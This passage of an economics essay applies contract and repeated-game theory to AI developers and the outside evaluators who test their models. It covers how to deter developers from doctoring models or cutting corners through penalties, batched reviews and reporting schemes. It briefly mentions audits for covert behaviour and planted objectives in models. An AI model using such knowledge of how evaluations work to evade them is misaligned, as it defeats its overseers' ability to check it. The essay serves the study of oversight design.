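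Macleod (1999), in *A Note on the Optimality of Bonus Pay*, considers a worker and an employer who may disagree about the worker's performance. The worker gets a bonus whenever the employer finds the work acceptable, and the employer pays a penalty whenever the worker disputes a bad evaluation. The arrangement becomes more efficient as their views become more correlated, but Chan and Zheng (2009) find that correlation increases the loss in a contract that runs over several periods.

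Burning money can make a private report credible, but Khalil, Lawarree and Scott (2013), in *Private Monitoring, Collusion and the Timing of Information*, warn that it can be extremely wasteful. Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort show that it is rarely the best choice if the parties can adjust the amount of work instead. In their model, a seller may overstate its costs, and the buyer privately gets a hint about the true costs. The buyer orders more and pays more if the hint supports the seller's claim, and orders less and pays less if the hint contradicts it. The contract sets quantities and prices so that the buyer is equally well off in either case and has no reason to lie about the hint.

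A developer that buys testing from an evaluator could use such a contract to discourage inflated quotes, if it can still change the amount of testing after it gets the hint. Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort find that money burning becomes more attractive when the amount of work is fixed in advance. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer to that case. The model also concerns hidden costs rather than hidden conduct. Once an evaluator suspects that a developer doctored an AI model, only the consequences of that conduct can still change.

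### Payments that no court enforces

A court may be unable to enforce a fine even when both parties see the result, because a finding like "the model behaved suspiciously on new tasks" is hard to prove to a judge. In *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003), the economist Jonathan Levin studied parties whose only reason to pay each other is the value of their future dealings.

Suppose that both see a bad result and the developer owes 0.625. It can refuse to pay, but the evaluator will notice at once and can end the relationship. The audit result is noisy, but whether the money arrived is not. Future rounds are worth δ/(1 − δ) to each party, so the developer pays if

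0.625 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), that is, if δ ≥ 0.385.

This is only slightly above the threshold of 1/3 that applies when the parties observe each other's conduct perfectly. At δ = 0.9, continuing the relationship is worth 9 to the developer, so it would pay up to that amount to keep it going.

Levin's general condition is that the gap between the highest and lowest payments a contract can call for must not exceed what the relationship is worth to both parties together from the next period on. How they split that value matters less, because a fixed payment each period can give more of it to whichever party is more tempted to walk away. As long as both parties see the results, they can also settle every reward and punishment in money straight away, so they can use the same contract in every period.

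When only one party sees the result, something must be lost after a bad report, and without a court the parties have little to destroy except the relationship. Levin found that if the evaluating party reveals its assessment each period, the best contract pays a bonus after acceptable performance and ends the relationship after poor performance. (Fuchs, as Lang notes, showed that announcing the assessment only once, at the end, is better.)

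The running example shows why the evaluator would report truthfully under such a contract. Suppose for now that only the developer is tempted and δ is 0.9.

- The developer pays the evaluator a fee of about 0.28 at the start of each round.
- After a good result, the evaluator pays back about 0.31.
- After a bad result, the evaluator keeps the money, and a public lottery ends the relationship with a probability of about 3.6%.

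The evaluator saves 0.31 by reporting a bad result, but a 3.6% chance of losing the relationship reduces its expected future value by the same amount, so it gains nothing by lying. The developer loses the repayment and an equal amount of future value, a total of 0.625, which is just enough to deter it.

Under Levin's contract, each party earns about 0.969 per round. Without payments, deterring the developer by threatening to end the relationship leaves each with 0.9375, and it works only if both see the result. Payments halve the loss because ending the relationship always hurts the evaluator too, and this harm offsets what the evaluator gains by withholding money from the developer. The parties can then end the relationship less often, so an honest one lasts about 280 rounds on average instead of 135. If both parties are tempted and each reports on the other, each earns about 0.94, compared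 with about 0.87 without payments.

The relationship's future value limits how large a punishment can be, whereas a court could order the parties to burn any amount they can afford. If only the developer is tempted to cheat, the contract works when δ is above about 0.24. But it would fail even at δ = 0.9 if the evaluator could immediately replace the developer with an equally good partner. The evaluator would then lose nothing if the relationship ended, so it would report bad results to keep the fee.

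### Dismissal compared with money burning

Macleod concluded that an optimal contract uses bonuses and does not need the threat of dismissal. Bester and Münster argue that dismissal is nevertheless a cheaper way to keep an evaluating party honest. Burning money costs an employer the same amount whether or not the worker did well, but dismissing a good worker costs it more than dismissing a bad one. When a bad report leads to dismissal, an employer that falsely reports bad work therefore loses more than one that reports it truthfully.

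In one numerical example, a project is worth 10 if it goes well and 6 if it goes badly. Only the employer sees the outcome, but a public signal indicates it correctly 75% of the time. Dismissing the worker early destroys a fixed share of the project's value. If that share is 30%, the employer loses 3 when a dismissal follows a false bad report and 1.8 when it follows a true one.

The best contract dismisses the worker only if the employer reports failure while the public signal indicates success. It adds money burning only if dismissal destroys less than about 21% of the project's value, since even certain dismissal is then too weak a deterrent. At 10%, for example, the employer also burns about 1.23. Even under this contract, the worker's effort is only 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1 if dismissal destroys a quarter of the project or more, compared with 0.8 if the parties could contract on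 effort.

The public signal can expose the employer to a penalty for lying without affecting the worker's pay. A noisy shared check could have the same role in an audit. Even if it is too unreliable to justify fining a developer, it might still discourage an evaluator from inventing a bad result.

Bester and Münster also find that if dismissal destroys more of the project's value as time passes, the employer can avoid burning money entirely by waiting to report until the threat of dismissal is strong enough by itself.

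Their advantage disappears in the running example as it stands. Each party expects the other to be honest, so the evaluator treats a bad result as a false alarm and values the partnership just as much after it as before. The evaluator therefore loses as much by ending the relationship after a good result as after a bad one, just as it would by burning money.

An evaluator can probably learn something about a developer from real results. Some developers may be under constant pressure to doctor models, and an evaluator that gets a bad result will suspect that its partner is one of them. Suppose the future of the relationship is worth 10 to the evaluator after a good result but only 6 after a bad one. If the evaluator reports a bad result, the developer pays it 0.625 and the relationship ends with a probability of 8%.

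| What the evaluator saw | Payment for reporting bad | Expected cost of an ending | Net gain from reporting bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good result** | 0.625 | 0.8 | −0.175 |
| **Bad result** | 0.625 | 0.48 | 0.145 |

The evaluator now strictly prefers to report the truth, even though it collects the fine. This is the clearest case in which a payment between the two parties can depend on a private result. The evaluator must value honest developers more than dishonest ones, which it would not do if it cared only about its fee. The payment must also fall between what the evaluator loses when its work with a dishonest developer ends and what it loses when its work with an honest one ends.

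### Renegotiating the punishment

Suppose the evaluator has reported a bad result and the developer is about to pay a penalty of 0.625 to an outsider. Both would be better off if they cancelled the penalty and the developer gave half that amount to the evaluator. An evaluator that expects this deal earns about 0.31 from every bad report, so it will always report a bad result. The developer then pays however it behaves, so it goes back to cutting corners. Lang treats this as a major weakness of paying outsiders.

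This weakness is hard to avoid because it follows from the impossibility argument itself. After a bad report, the developer must lose something that the evaluator does not gain. Whether the loss is money or the relationship, there is usually some bargain at that point that both would prefer. If they have just ended a partnership worth more than 9 to each of them, they have a strong reason to restart it, and if they always do, the threat of ending it is not a deterrent.

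Shared results largely remove the need to punish a developer by ending the relationship. In Levin's model, if the developer refuses to pay a fine that both parties know it owes, they can continue on terms that give all the future value to the evaluator. This punishes the developer as much as ending the relationship would, but it destroys no value, and no other bargain would be better for both. With private results, the evaluator would invent bad results to obtain those terms.

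Lang proposes punishing the worker with a gamble instead of a payment to an outsider. In his model, the employer cares only about the average payment, while the worker dislikes risk. After the worst evaluation, the worker's fixed wage becomes a gamble with the same average. The employer expects to pay the same amount, so it has no reason to lie, but the worker is worse off. The parties draw the outcome immediately after the report, so one of them has already won money at the other's expense and has no reason to renegotiate.

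The gamble deters only the party that dislikes risk more, which in safety testing is usually the evaluator. Suppose a small evaluator would give up 0.7 to avoid tossing a coin for 1.3. If a bad report from a large developer triggers that toss, the evaluator treats it much like a fine of 0.7. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would hardly care, because on average it neither gains nor loses. A gamble large enough to deter the developer would frighten the evaluator even more, so the evaluator would avoid giving bad reports. Lang's solution can therefore help a developer keep its evaluator honest, but it does little to help an evaluator keep a developer honest.

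In employment, the gamble can be stock options or arbitration with an uncertain outcome. Arbitration is more plausible for evaluators, because Anthropic's rule that they should hold no equity in the company they assess excludes stock. The rule is reasonable, since a shareholder has an interest in favourable findings.

Irreversible losses are also harder to renegotiate away. If a bad report delays a launch by two weeks, the parties could still agree to end the delay on its third day, but no agreement can give the developer back the time already lost. An evaluator convinced that the developer is a persistent cheat may not want to renegotiate, because continuing the relationship is worth little or nothing to it. A threat to end the relationship is therefore most believable when the evidence against the developer is strong, and least believable after the kind of isolated, ambiguous result that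 an honest developer will sometimes produce.

### An indifferent evaluator's reason to search

An evaluator that earns the same whatever it reports has no financial reason to lie or to investigate. The calculations above assume that it gets its result about the developer without effort. If getting the result takes work, an evaluator under a money-burning contract can skip it, report a good result every time and earn just as much.

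The penalty for bad results about the evaluator solves part of this problem. In the running example, the developer gets its own result about how well the evaluator searched, and burning 0.625 after a bad one makes shallow searching unprofitable. The penalty covers work that the developer can judge, but it covers far fewer of the checks on the developer itself, such as confirming that the tested model is the one customers will use. An honest developer may not notice that the evaluator skipped this check, and a dishonest one will welcome the omission.

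The strict incentives that follow from Bester and Münster's argument give the evaluator some reason to check, but perhaps not much. In the last table, an evaluator that always reports a good result without checking loses 0.145 each time a check would have come back bad. With an honest developer, that happens in one round out of ten, so checking is worth about 0.015 per round. The evaluator would skip any check that cost more. A larger payment combined with a greater risk of the relationship ending could make checking worth more, but false alarms would then destroy more of the relationship's value.

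Motives other than money may matter more. METR's staff presumably want to know whether a model is dangerous. Pride in thorough work undermines the two-state scheme, but it helps with money burning or a flat fee, because the evaluator never has to do bad work and gains nothing by lying. But small pressures toward leniency can sway an evaluator just as easily when its payment doesn't depend on its report, and losing 0.45 in expected future business for a harsh report is a large pressure.

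## Judging results in batches and comparing reports

Under money burning, false alarms reduce an honest developer's payoff by 0.0625 per round. The evaluator can reduce this loss by saving up its results and judging them together. The idea comes from *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991), a study of two partners who see the same noisy results. Chan and Zhang summarize its finding in *The Value of Linking* (2015). If the partners see each result at once, they must punish a bad one immediately, which lowers their payoffs. If the results arrive late, one threatened punishment can deter misconduct in several rounds.

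Unlike the partners in that model, who have no control over the delay, an evaluator with private results can create one by saying nothing. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, worked out how an employer who privately judges a worker should do this.

### One threat for several rounds

Suppose that only the developer is tempted and that results are independent. The evaluator gives no feedback for two rounds, which form a review block. If both results were bad, the developer then loses an amount Z. Otherwise it loses nothing. Ignoring discounting within the block, an honest developer gets two bad results with probability α², or 1%. Cutting corners in one round raises this to dα, or 9%, so it does not pay if

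(dα − α²)Z ≥ g, that is, if Z ≥ 0.5/0.08 = 6.25.

The honest developer's expected loss is 1% of 6.25, which is 0.0625 for the two-round block, or 0.03125 per round. In a block of T rounds, the loss has to be g/((d − α)αᵀ⁻¹), and the honest developer's expected loss over the whole block is gα/(d − α) for any T.

| Rounds in block | Loss needed | Chance that an honest developer suffers it | Expected cost per round |
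|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.625 | 10% | 0.0625 |
| **2** | 6.25 | 1% | 0.0313 |
| **3** | 62.5 | 0.1% | 0.0208 |

Batching helps because the same threat deters cutting corners in every round. Making punishment rarer doesn't help in itself, since the loss grows in proportion. A developer deciding whether to cut corners in either round faces the full loss of 6.25. Cutting corners in both rounds is even less attractive, because it gains 1 but raises the chance of the loss to 81%, for an expected loss of about 5.

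The loss must follow only an unbroken run of bad results. If the developer also lost something after a bad result followed by a good one, it would have some reason to cut corners in the second round to avoid a good result.

A court could enforce a payment of any size to an outsider. Without a court, the parties can lose only what their relationship is worth, about 10 to each at δ = 0.9, which is enough for batches of two rounds. After two bad results, the parties could combine a payment and a lottery, as in Levin's contract. The evaluator would receive about 3.1, and the relationship would have about a one-in-three chance of ending. Batches of three rounds need a loss of 62.5, more than the relationship is worth to both parties together. The threat of ending it would be enough only if δ were considerably higher.

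Fuchs shows that as the parties become more patient, they can use longer blocks and the loss per round approaches zero. For less patient parties, erasing the record after each block is generally not optimal, and bad results from long ago should still count.

The all-bad rule would be hard to defend in safety testing. In a ten-round block, a developer caught doctoring its model nine times would lose nothing if the tenth result was good. The rule deters doctoring because a developer considers the possible loss before it acts, but few evaluators could explain to the public why nine bad results had no consequence.

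### Why the evaluator has to keep quiet

Suppose the evaluator tells the developer after the first round that its result was good. The developer then knows it cannot suffer the loss, which requires two bad results, so it gains 0.5 by cutting corners in the second round. A developer that was honest in the first round gets a good result nine times out of ten.

The evaluator could restore the incentive with a separate penalty of 0.625 for a bad second result, but that would remove the saving. After a good first result, the second round then costs 0.0625 in expectation. To deter cutting corners in the first round, the expected loss after a bad first result must be 0.625 higher, or 0.6875. The average over both cases is

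0.9 × 0.0625 + 0.1 × 0.6875 = 0.125,

which is exactly the cost of judging the two rounds separately.

If the parties don't discount the future, the best batching contract fails when the developer gets any informative feedback. Discounting allows a little feedback, because a gain from cutting corners in the second round is worth slightly less at the outset than the same gain in the first. At δ = 0.9, the developer stays honest in the second round as long as it thinks there is at least a 9% chance that its first result was bad. It starts at 10%, so the evaluator's feedback can lower the developer's estimate by at most one percentage point. Telling the developer that its first result was good would lower the estimate to zero, which is too low to keep the developer honest.

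Fuchs proves more generally that any employment contract can be replaced by one with the same payoffs, a fixed wage, no bonuses and no feedback until the employer dismisses the worker. Even under that contract, a worker who still has the job can infer that their record is not too bad.

Evaluators who work inside a company find it hard to keep this kind of silence. If an assessor suddenly asks for a second set of training logs, the developer can infer that it has probably seen something it did not like. When METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring system, they worked on OpenAI's devices, which made their notes less private. There is no sign that OpenAI read them, but batching requires that the developer can't easily find out how its review is going, and current arrangements were not designed to prevent that.

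### When a developer can guess its score

If the two parties' results are correlated, a developer can learn something about the evaluator's result even when the evaluator stays silent. In the correlated case described earlier, a developer that gets a good result about the evaluator can infer that the test environment was probably working. It then puts the chance that the evaluator got a bad result at only 5.6%, below the 9% needed to keep it honest, so it cuts corners in the second round.

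Chan and Zheng (2009), in *Optimal Efficiency-Wage Contracts with Subjective Evaluation*, measure correlation as the fraction by which a party's good result lowers its estimate of the chance that the other party got a bad one. Here the estimate falls from 10% to 5.6%, a correlation of 0.44. The simple all-bad rule still works only if the correlation is at most 1 − δ, which is 0.1 in the running example. This limit is lower when the parties are more patient.

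Above that limit, the best contract also penalizes some developers that began well. In a two-round block, a developer loses about 6.5 after two bad results and about 0.2 after a good result followed by a bad one. It loses nothing if the second result is good. A developer that improves therefore does better than one that deteriorates, even though each got one good result and one bad. The expected cost of the block is 0.084, compared with 0.0625 if the results were independent and 0.119 if the evaluator judged each round separately, with discounting included in both comparison figures. Longer blocks help less than before, because at least 44% of the cost of judging rounds separately remains however many rounds a block has.

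Chan and Zheng also propose a repair that uses payments and reports. After each round except the last, the developer tells the evaluator whether its own result was good. Reporting a good result earns the developer a bonus of 0.56 but also multiplies the loss it may face at the end, by 18 if the evaluator's result in that round was bad and by zero if the evaluator's result was good. Reporting a bad result earns no bonus and leaves the possible loss unchanged.

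An honest developer with a good result has a 1-in-18 chance that the evaluator's was bad, so its expected multiplier is 1, and its own results no longer affect the loss it should expect. If it cuts corners, claiming a good result is dangerous, because the evaluator's result is probably bad and the multiplier would be 18. So it must admit to a bad result and forgo the bonus, which an honest developer earns nine times out of ten. The bonus is worth 0.5 on average, as much as the developer gains by cutting corners.

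With this repair, the expected loss for a block stays at about 0.07 however long the block lasts. But the actual loss can become enormous, because each further round can multiply it by 18. The evaluator must also be trustworthy, because it would avoid paying the bonus whenever it gave the developer a reason to report a bad result.

### Counting bad results, and calling witnesses

When both parties are tempted, each can judge the other over a block of rounds, and both can disclose their results at the end. Olivier Compte proved in 1998 that this can make the loss per round negligible if the parties are very patient and their results are independent. Chan and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Evident Events and the Value of Linking*, describe a simple version that penalizes a party only for bad results beyond a threshold number.

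In a block of 1,000 rounds, an honest developer can expect about 100 bad results, give or take ten or so. If the threshold is 70 and the developer pays slightly more than 0.625 for each bad result above it, an honest developer pays for about 30 bad results, or roughly 0.019 per round instead of 0.0625. It has less than one chance in a thousand of ending below 70, where an extra bad result would cost nothing. Because the developer can learn nothing about the evaluator's results from its own, it never has reason to expect a total below 70. Neither party's payment depends on its own report, so neither has a reason to lie.

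Counting bad results suits safety testing better than the all-bad rule, because one good result no longer cancels the bad ones. But 1,000 weekly rounds would take 19 years. Running more tests per week would not shorten this, because each round is a new decision by the developer about whether to be honest. If the developer doctors its model once, that decision affects every test the evaluator then runs on it.

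Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, also writing in 1998, used other parties as witnesses to a deviation. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024) summarizes their conditions as requiring that, for every pair of parties, the results of everyone else reveal whether one of the two deviated, and which one. The guilty party can then compensate an innocent one without loss overall. The witnesses' future payoffs do not depend on what they report, so they have no reason to lie.

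With only a developer and an evaluator, there are no witnesses. OpenAI's four embedded assessors may be poor witnesses for one another because each examines something different. For example, Transluce's work on alignment tests may reveal little about how hard Apollo looked for covert behaviour. McLean and colleagues weaken the conditions by also using the reports of the two parties in question, and they give everyone a strict incentive to report truthfully rather than leaving them indifferent.

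*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies Kandori and Matsushima's theorem to companies that promise to tell one another about security breaches. Each company benefits from what the others disclose but would rather hide its own breaches, and none can verify that the others have disclosed everything. Patient companies can sustain full disclosure if enough companies take part and report their suspicions on a common platform. The temptation to hide breaches resembles a developer's temptation to withhold logs, so a group of developers and evaluators might use a similar platform.

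A second developer can help without acting as a witness. Fuchs suggests a tournament, in which an employer commits to paying a fixed prize to the better of two workers. In the running example, the evaluator would pay 1.25 to the developer with the better result, tossing a coin if they tied. Cutting corners lowers a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 10%, which costs it 0.5 in expected prize money. The evaluator pays 1.25 whoever wins, so it has no financial reason to misreport, and nobody burns any money. But the developers could collude, or one could bribe the evaluator. Rival AI companies might also object to paying each other according to an evaluator's private opinion.

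### Turning correlation into a check

Correlation makes it easier for a party to guess its score, but it also makes lies easier to detect. If the developer and the evaluator often get bad results together, a developer that never reports one when the evaluator does is probably hiding something. Chan and Zhang (2016), in *Approximate efficiency in repeated games with side-payments and correlated signals*, use this to reach nearly the full value of honest conduct under any pattern of correlation. Their theorem requires the parties to be very patient and able to send messages, and it has four further conditions:

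- Each party can observe its own payoff.
- Any departure from the efficient outcome by one party reduces the parties' total payoff.
- The parties can pay each other after each round.
- Every combination of results is possible, whatever the parties do.

Most earlier theorems also required deviations to be statistically detectable, meaning that every deviation had to change the pattern of results the other parties would see under honest conduct. Chan and Zhang do not need this requirement. If the developer cut corners in a way that did not affect the evaluator's results, the evaluator's payoff would not change either, because it depends only on the evaluator's own conduct and results. Since the total payoff must fall, the developer must lose, so it never gains from an undetectable deviation.

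The parties are honest throughout a block, then reveal their results and settle up. Three payments keep them honest.

The main payment gives each party a stake in the other's payoff. If the evaluator reports a total payoff below a target, the developer receives a penalty equal to the shortfall, and the developer's report determines the evaluator's penalty in the same way. In the running example, cutting corners gains the developer 0.5 but costs the evaluator 1.5, so a developer that bears both effects loses 1. The target is slightly higher than the total an honest pair would normally reach, so the penalty nearly always changes with what the developer does.

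The exception arises when a party can guess that the target has already been passed. After an unusual run of good results, the developer may infer that the evaluator has done well too. The developer could then harm the evaluator further without losing anything. A side bet solves this by having the evaluator pay the developer a bonus equal to any excess over the target, which restores the developer's stake in how well the evaluator does. But if the bonus depended directly on the evaluator's payoff, the evaluator would want to keep that payoff down, so Chan and Zhang make the bet depend on a score computed from both parties' results. The table gives the score for one round in the correlated example.

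| | Evaluator's result good | Evaluator's result bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's result good** | 1.03 | 1.95 |
| **Developer's result bad** | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The evaluator expects a score of exactly 1 after either result, so neither leads it to expect to pay. The developer expects 1.08 after a good result and 0.25 after a bad one, which are also its best estimates of the evaluator's payoff. Over a long block, the developer is therefore almost sure to receive the bonus whenever the evaluator's total exceeds the target, while the evaluator is almost sure it will owe nothing.

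The last payment rewards truthful reports. Each party pays a small penalty that is larger the more surprising the other's report is, given its own. A party with a good result thinks the other's result was good with 94% probability, while a party with a bad result puts the probability at 50%. Reporting a bad result as good more than doubles the average penalty, and reporting a good result as bad more than triples it. The penalty can be tiny because the bets leave very little to gain from lying.

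The theorem is impressive but far from practical. The target in the proof exceeds the expected payoff by T^(2/3) in a block of T rounds, so an honest party loses about T^(2/3) per block on average. In the running example, a block needs more than 4,000 rounds before this loss is smaller than the loss from judging every round separately. The proof also assumes δ is at least 1 − 1/T², or about 0.99999994 for a block of that length. A tighter construction could do better, but probably not by enough to help parties with a δ of 0.9.

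The condition on payoffs is a more basic problem. The evaluator's average payoff is 1 with an honest developer and −0.5 with one that cuts corners. For the evaluator to observe its payoff in each round, it would have to receive about 1.19 whenever its result was good and −0.69 whenever it was bad. In reality, an evaluator that vouches for a doctored model may not be harmed until somebody exposes the deception, perhaps years later. The evaluator cannot see the harm from the most successful deceptions, so the argument that an undetectable deviation is never tempting fails for them.

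The condition on total payoffs can also fail, as in the earlier example where a big launch means the developer gains more from cutting corners than the evaluator loses. The mechanism would then help the two collude.

Chan and Zhang find that the approach can work without payments under tighter restrictions. Instead of paying each other, the parties shift value between them by changing their conduct. This is more likely to work if payoffs depend more on conduct than on chance variation in the results.

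### Losses that batching cannot remove

Batching has no value when the parties share a result that does not show who was at fault. Suppose both parties see a single verdict on the whole engagement, which is bad 10% of the time if both are honest and 90% if either cuts corners. Each must lose 0.625 after a bad verdict, since neither can be allowed to profit from it. Both know about a bad verdict immediately, just like a developer that gets feedback after every round. The average loss therefore stays at 0.0625 each per round, however long the block is.

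Chan and Zhang's 2021 paper generalizes this point. An event is self-evident if, whenever it occurs, every party knows that it has, knows that the others know, and so on. Incentives after one self-evident event cannot substitute for incentives after another, because the parties know which one occurred. If the total loss has to vary between such events within a single round, the average loss per round is always at least the loss caused by that variation. For example, if a shared verdict does not show who is to blame, using a longer block cannot eliminate the resulting loss.

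The minimum is zero if the shared results identify who was at fault, because the party at fault can then pay a fine to the other party. It is also zero if any combination of the parties' results can occur, even if their results rarely differ. Then neither party ever knows what the other saw, and nothing that distinguishes one combination from another is self-evident. Any unusual batch of results must look surprising to at least one party, given what that party saw. The contract can make that party pay the bonuses, which it always thought it was very unlikely to have to pay.

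This reverses the earlier finding that, without messages, small differences between nearly shared results can undermine the threat of withdrawal. If the parties can use messages and payments and are patient enough, the same differences let them avoid a loss that fully shared results would impose. The two transcript readers who agree 98% of the time could in principle do better than two who always agree. But the theorem holds only in the limit of very long blocks and very patient parties, and the blocks may need to be extremely long when results are almost shared.

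Chan and Zhang prove that parties can approach this minimum if any deviation that gives a party more information also reduces its payoff, even slightly. A developer that could read an evaluator's notes without reducing its own payoff would violate this condition.

### Hazards that cannot wait

A review block might last months. If an evaluator discovers in the first week that a model will help build a weapon, it has to tell the developer immediately. A contract that required silence until the end of a block would be indefensible without an exception for such findings.

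In principle, batching need not cover hazards, because a hazard is a finding about the model and not about the developer's conduct. The evaluator could therefore send hazard notices at once, without penalty, and withhold its judgement of the developer's conduct until the end. Penalizing the notices would be a mistake anyway, because it would give the developer a reason to hide hazards. Batching also could not reduce the loss from such a penalty, because both parties see the notice.

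The separation works perfectly only if a notice reveals nothing about the audit result. That is doubtful, because evaluators probably find more hazards when a developer gives them real access. A notice may therefore suggest to the developer that the evaluator saw nothing suspicious. Suppose a hazard notice is half as likely after a bad audit result as after a good one. A developer that receives a notice in the first round of a two-round block then lowers its estimate that the result was bad from 10% to about 5%, which is below the 9% it needs to stay honest.

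To fix this, the evaluator can add a penalty of about 0.26 for a bad second-round result that follows a notice. An honest developer incurs this penalty one time in ten, so its expected loss is only about 0.03 per notice. If notices are rare, most of the saving from batching remains.

Some breaches are dangerous in themselves. If a developer releases a different model from the one it submitted for testing, customers may be using a system that nobody has checked. The evaluator cannot warn anyone about this without also disclosing a bad audit result. But if it always discloses bad results at once, a developer that hears nothing can infer that it has had none so far. At δ = 0.9, the evaluator can disclose at most about 11% of bad results early without leading an honest developer that hears nothing to start cutting corners. At δ = 0.99, the limit is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore disclose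 less early when the parties are more patient, even though patient parties could benefit most from long blocks.

It is better to penalize dangerous breaches immediately than to batch them. Honest developers lose little from this if the evidence of a breach is strong. In the earlier example with graded results, an honest developer lost about 0.01 per round when only severe results were penalized. That is a third of the loss from a two-round block, and there is no delay. An evaluator that can gather such evidence has little need for batching, but others might still batch their ambiguous results, provided that nothing dangerous is hidden among them.

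## How much noise a lasting relationship can tolerate

The two-state scheme, in which a party sometimes responds to a bad result by cutting corners, fails in the running example once results are wrong a third of the time. At δ = 0.9 the limit is slightly lower, about 31.5%. A better scheme might tolerate more error. By Matsushima's theorem, sufficiently patient parties can sustain honest testing at any error rate below 50% if their errors are independent.

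A developer and an evaluator with a δ of 0.9 fall between these two answers. A general bound limits what the best scheme could achieve at their level of patience.

### A bound on every strategy

Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that in any equilibrium, for each party and each way of departing from the plan,

deviation gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

All three quantities are averages over the whole relationship, with later rounds discounted. The deviation gain is what the party would gain per round by departing from the plan if nobody ever reacted. In the running example, this gain is close to 0.5 for a party that always cuts corners when the plan calls for honesty in nearly every round.

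Detectability, χ², measures how strongly the departure changes the distribution of results. For each possible result, take the difference between its probability under the plan and under the departure, and divide by its probability under the plan. Then square this number and average it over the results, using the probabilities under the plan. If a result can only be good or bad, this comes to

χ² = (d − α)²/(α(1 − α)).

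With α = 0.1 and d = 0.9, χ² is 0.64/0.09, or 7.11. It is zero when d equals α.

The payoff variance is how much a party's payoff varies from round to round when everyone follows the plan. If both parties were honest in every round, each would always get 1, so the variance would be zero and the bound would allow no gain from deviating. So as long as results are imperfect, no equilibrium keeps both honest in every round. The parties can reward and punish each other only through rounds with different payoffs, and some of those rounds have to occur.

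### Why the bound holds

The proof starts with a single round. A breach gains the developer 0.5 now, so to deter it, the developer's average payoff in later rounds must fall by at least 0.5 × (1 − δ)/δ, which is about 0.056 at δ = 0.9. A breach raises the chance of a bad result by only 80 percentage points, so that average must be about 0.069 lower after a bad result than after a good one. This is the punishment of 0.625 from earlier sections, expressed per round. An honest developer gets a bad result 10% of the time, so its average later payoff varies with a standard deviation of about 0.021. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no other way of tying rewards to results could deter the breach with a smaller standard deviation.

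Each later round must add its own fluctuation. A party's expected future payoffs can fluctuate only if its actual payoffs eventually do, and because of discounting, they must do so fairly soon. Adding up the variances over all rounds gives a lower bound on the variation in actual payoffs. In the example, their standard deviation must be at least 0.0625, three times the fluctuation that one round requires.

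The last step goes from individual rounds to averages. Giving strong incentives in some rounds and weak ones in others cannot reduce the average variation required. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the variation a round requires grows with the square of the deviation gain.

Earlier bounds considered one round at a time and grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). They were too loose, because a plan that makes much of the future depend on one round's result leaves less to motivate honesty in the others. Averaging over all rounds reduces the growth to the square root of 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99, the multiplier is about 10 instead of 99.

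The bound covers both shared and private results because Sugaya and Wolitzky prove it for an arrangement more favourable than either. A neutral mediator sees every result, the parties see none, and the mediator privately tells each party what to do in each round. The parties could sustain with this mediator anything they could sustain alone. The bound becomes tighter if the mediator has to rely on the parties' own reports, because a cheat could then also lie about its results. This makes no difference in the running example, because a party's own result contains no information about its own conduct.

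### What the bound allows at δ = 0.9

The table applies the bound to the running example. The deviation gain and χ² are calculated for parties that are honest in every round, which is a good approximation if they are honest in nearly every round. The last column gives the payoff under the two-state scheme for comparison.

| Error rate ε | Detectability χ² | Minimum standard deviation of payoffs | Payoff under the two-state scheme |
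|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 7.11 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| **20%** | 2.25 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| **30%** | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| **40%** | 0.17 | 0.41 | Fails |

Each of these standard deviations is possible on its own, because payoffs between −0.5 and 1.5 can have a standard deviation of up to 1. But payoffs vary only if the parties are sometimes dishonest. Sugaya and Wolitzky use this fact to put an upper limit on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a larger temptation. With the payoffs of the running example and results that are wrong 40% of the time, the same reasoning shows that both parties can be honest in at most 88% of rounds, with later rounds given less weight.

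No one knows whether any strategy reaches 88%, or even half of that. The two-state scheme already fails at this error rate, and a strategy that worked would probably require each party to reason about what the other had seen. The uncertainty extends to lower error rates. At a 30% error rate, the two-state scheme gives each party 0.625 per round, while the bound allows about 0.99. The bound becomes severe only when results are nearly worthless. Above an error rate of about 46%, both parties can be honest in at most half of all rounds.

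For shared results, Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse. If both parties see an independent result about each of them, and χ² is large enough relative to 1 − δ, they can sustain almost any outcome that is better for both than the one-round equilibrium. The bound therefore captures how patience and accuracy trade off, but the ratio it requires is far lower than the ratio their proof needs. In an example where the temptation and the exposure are both 1 and rounds are very frequent, an average payoff of 0.9 requires χ²/(1 − δ) to be at least 2, but their proof guarantees that payoff only once the ratio reaches about 340. For private results, they conjecture a similar guarantee if a mediator is available.

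### Rare but reliable evidence

When false alarms and missed breaches are not equally likely, χ² depends mainly on the false alarms. The AI agent that found a planted objective in 13% of attempts detects breaches too rarely for the two-state scheme, even if it raises no false alarms. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, its χ² would be 1.45, nearly twice that of a result that is wrong 30% of the time in both directions. If it wrongly flagged 10%, its χ² would be 0.01. Nobody measured its false alarm rate, so its value as a deterrent is unknown.

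A high χ² can be misleading when bad results are very rare. Suppose an audit catches 4% of breaches and wrongly flags one honest developer in 1,000. Its χ² is about 1.5, but deterring a breach would take a loss of 0.5/0.039, or nearly 13, after a bad result. Future honest testing is worth only 9 to the developer at δ = 0.9, so the parties cannot threaten a loss that large. Sugaya and Wolitzky's guarantee for shared results therefore requires that no result be too rare relative to 1 − δ.

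### When the parties can also pay each other

The bound assumes that nothing the parties do can rule out a combination of results that could otherwise occur. This excludes actions that the other party observes perfectly, such as payments. Arrangements with payments therefore need a separate calculation, and they can tolerate more error.

If both parties see the results, they can fine each other without a court as long as the fine, 0.5/(1 − 2ε), is no more than the future relationship is worth. At δ = 0.9, this condition holds for error rates (ε) up to about 47%, and the parties still lose nothing on average from false alarms.

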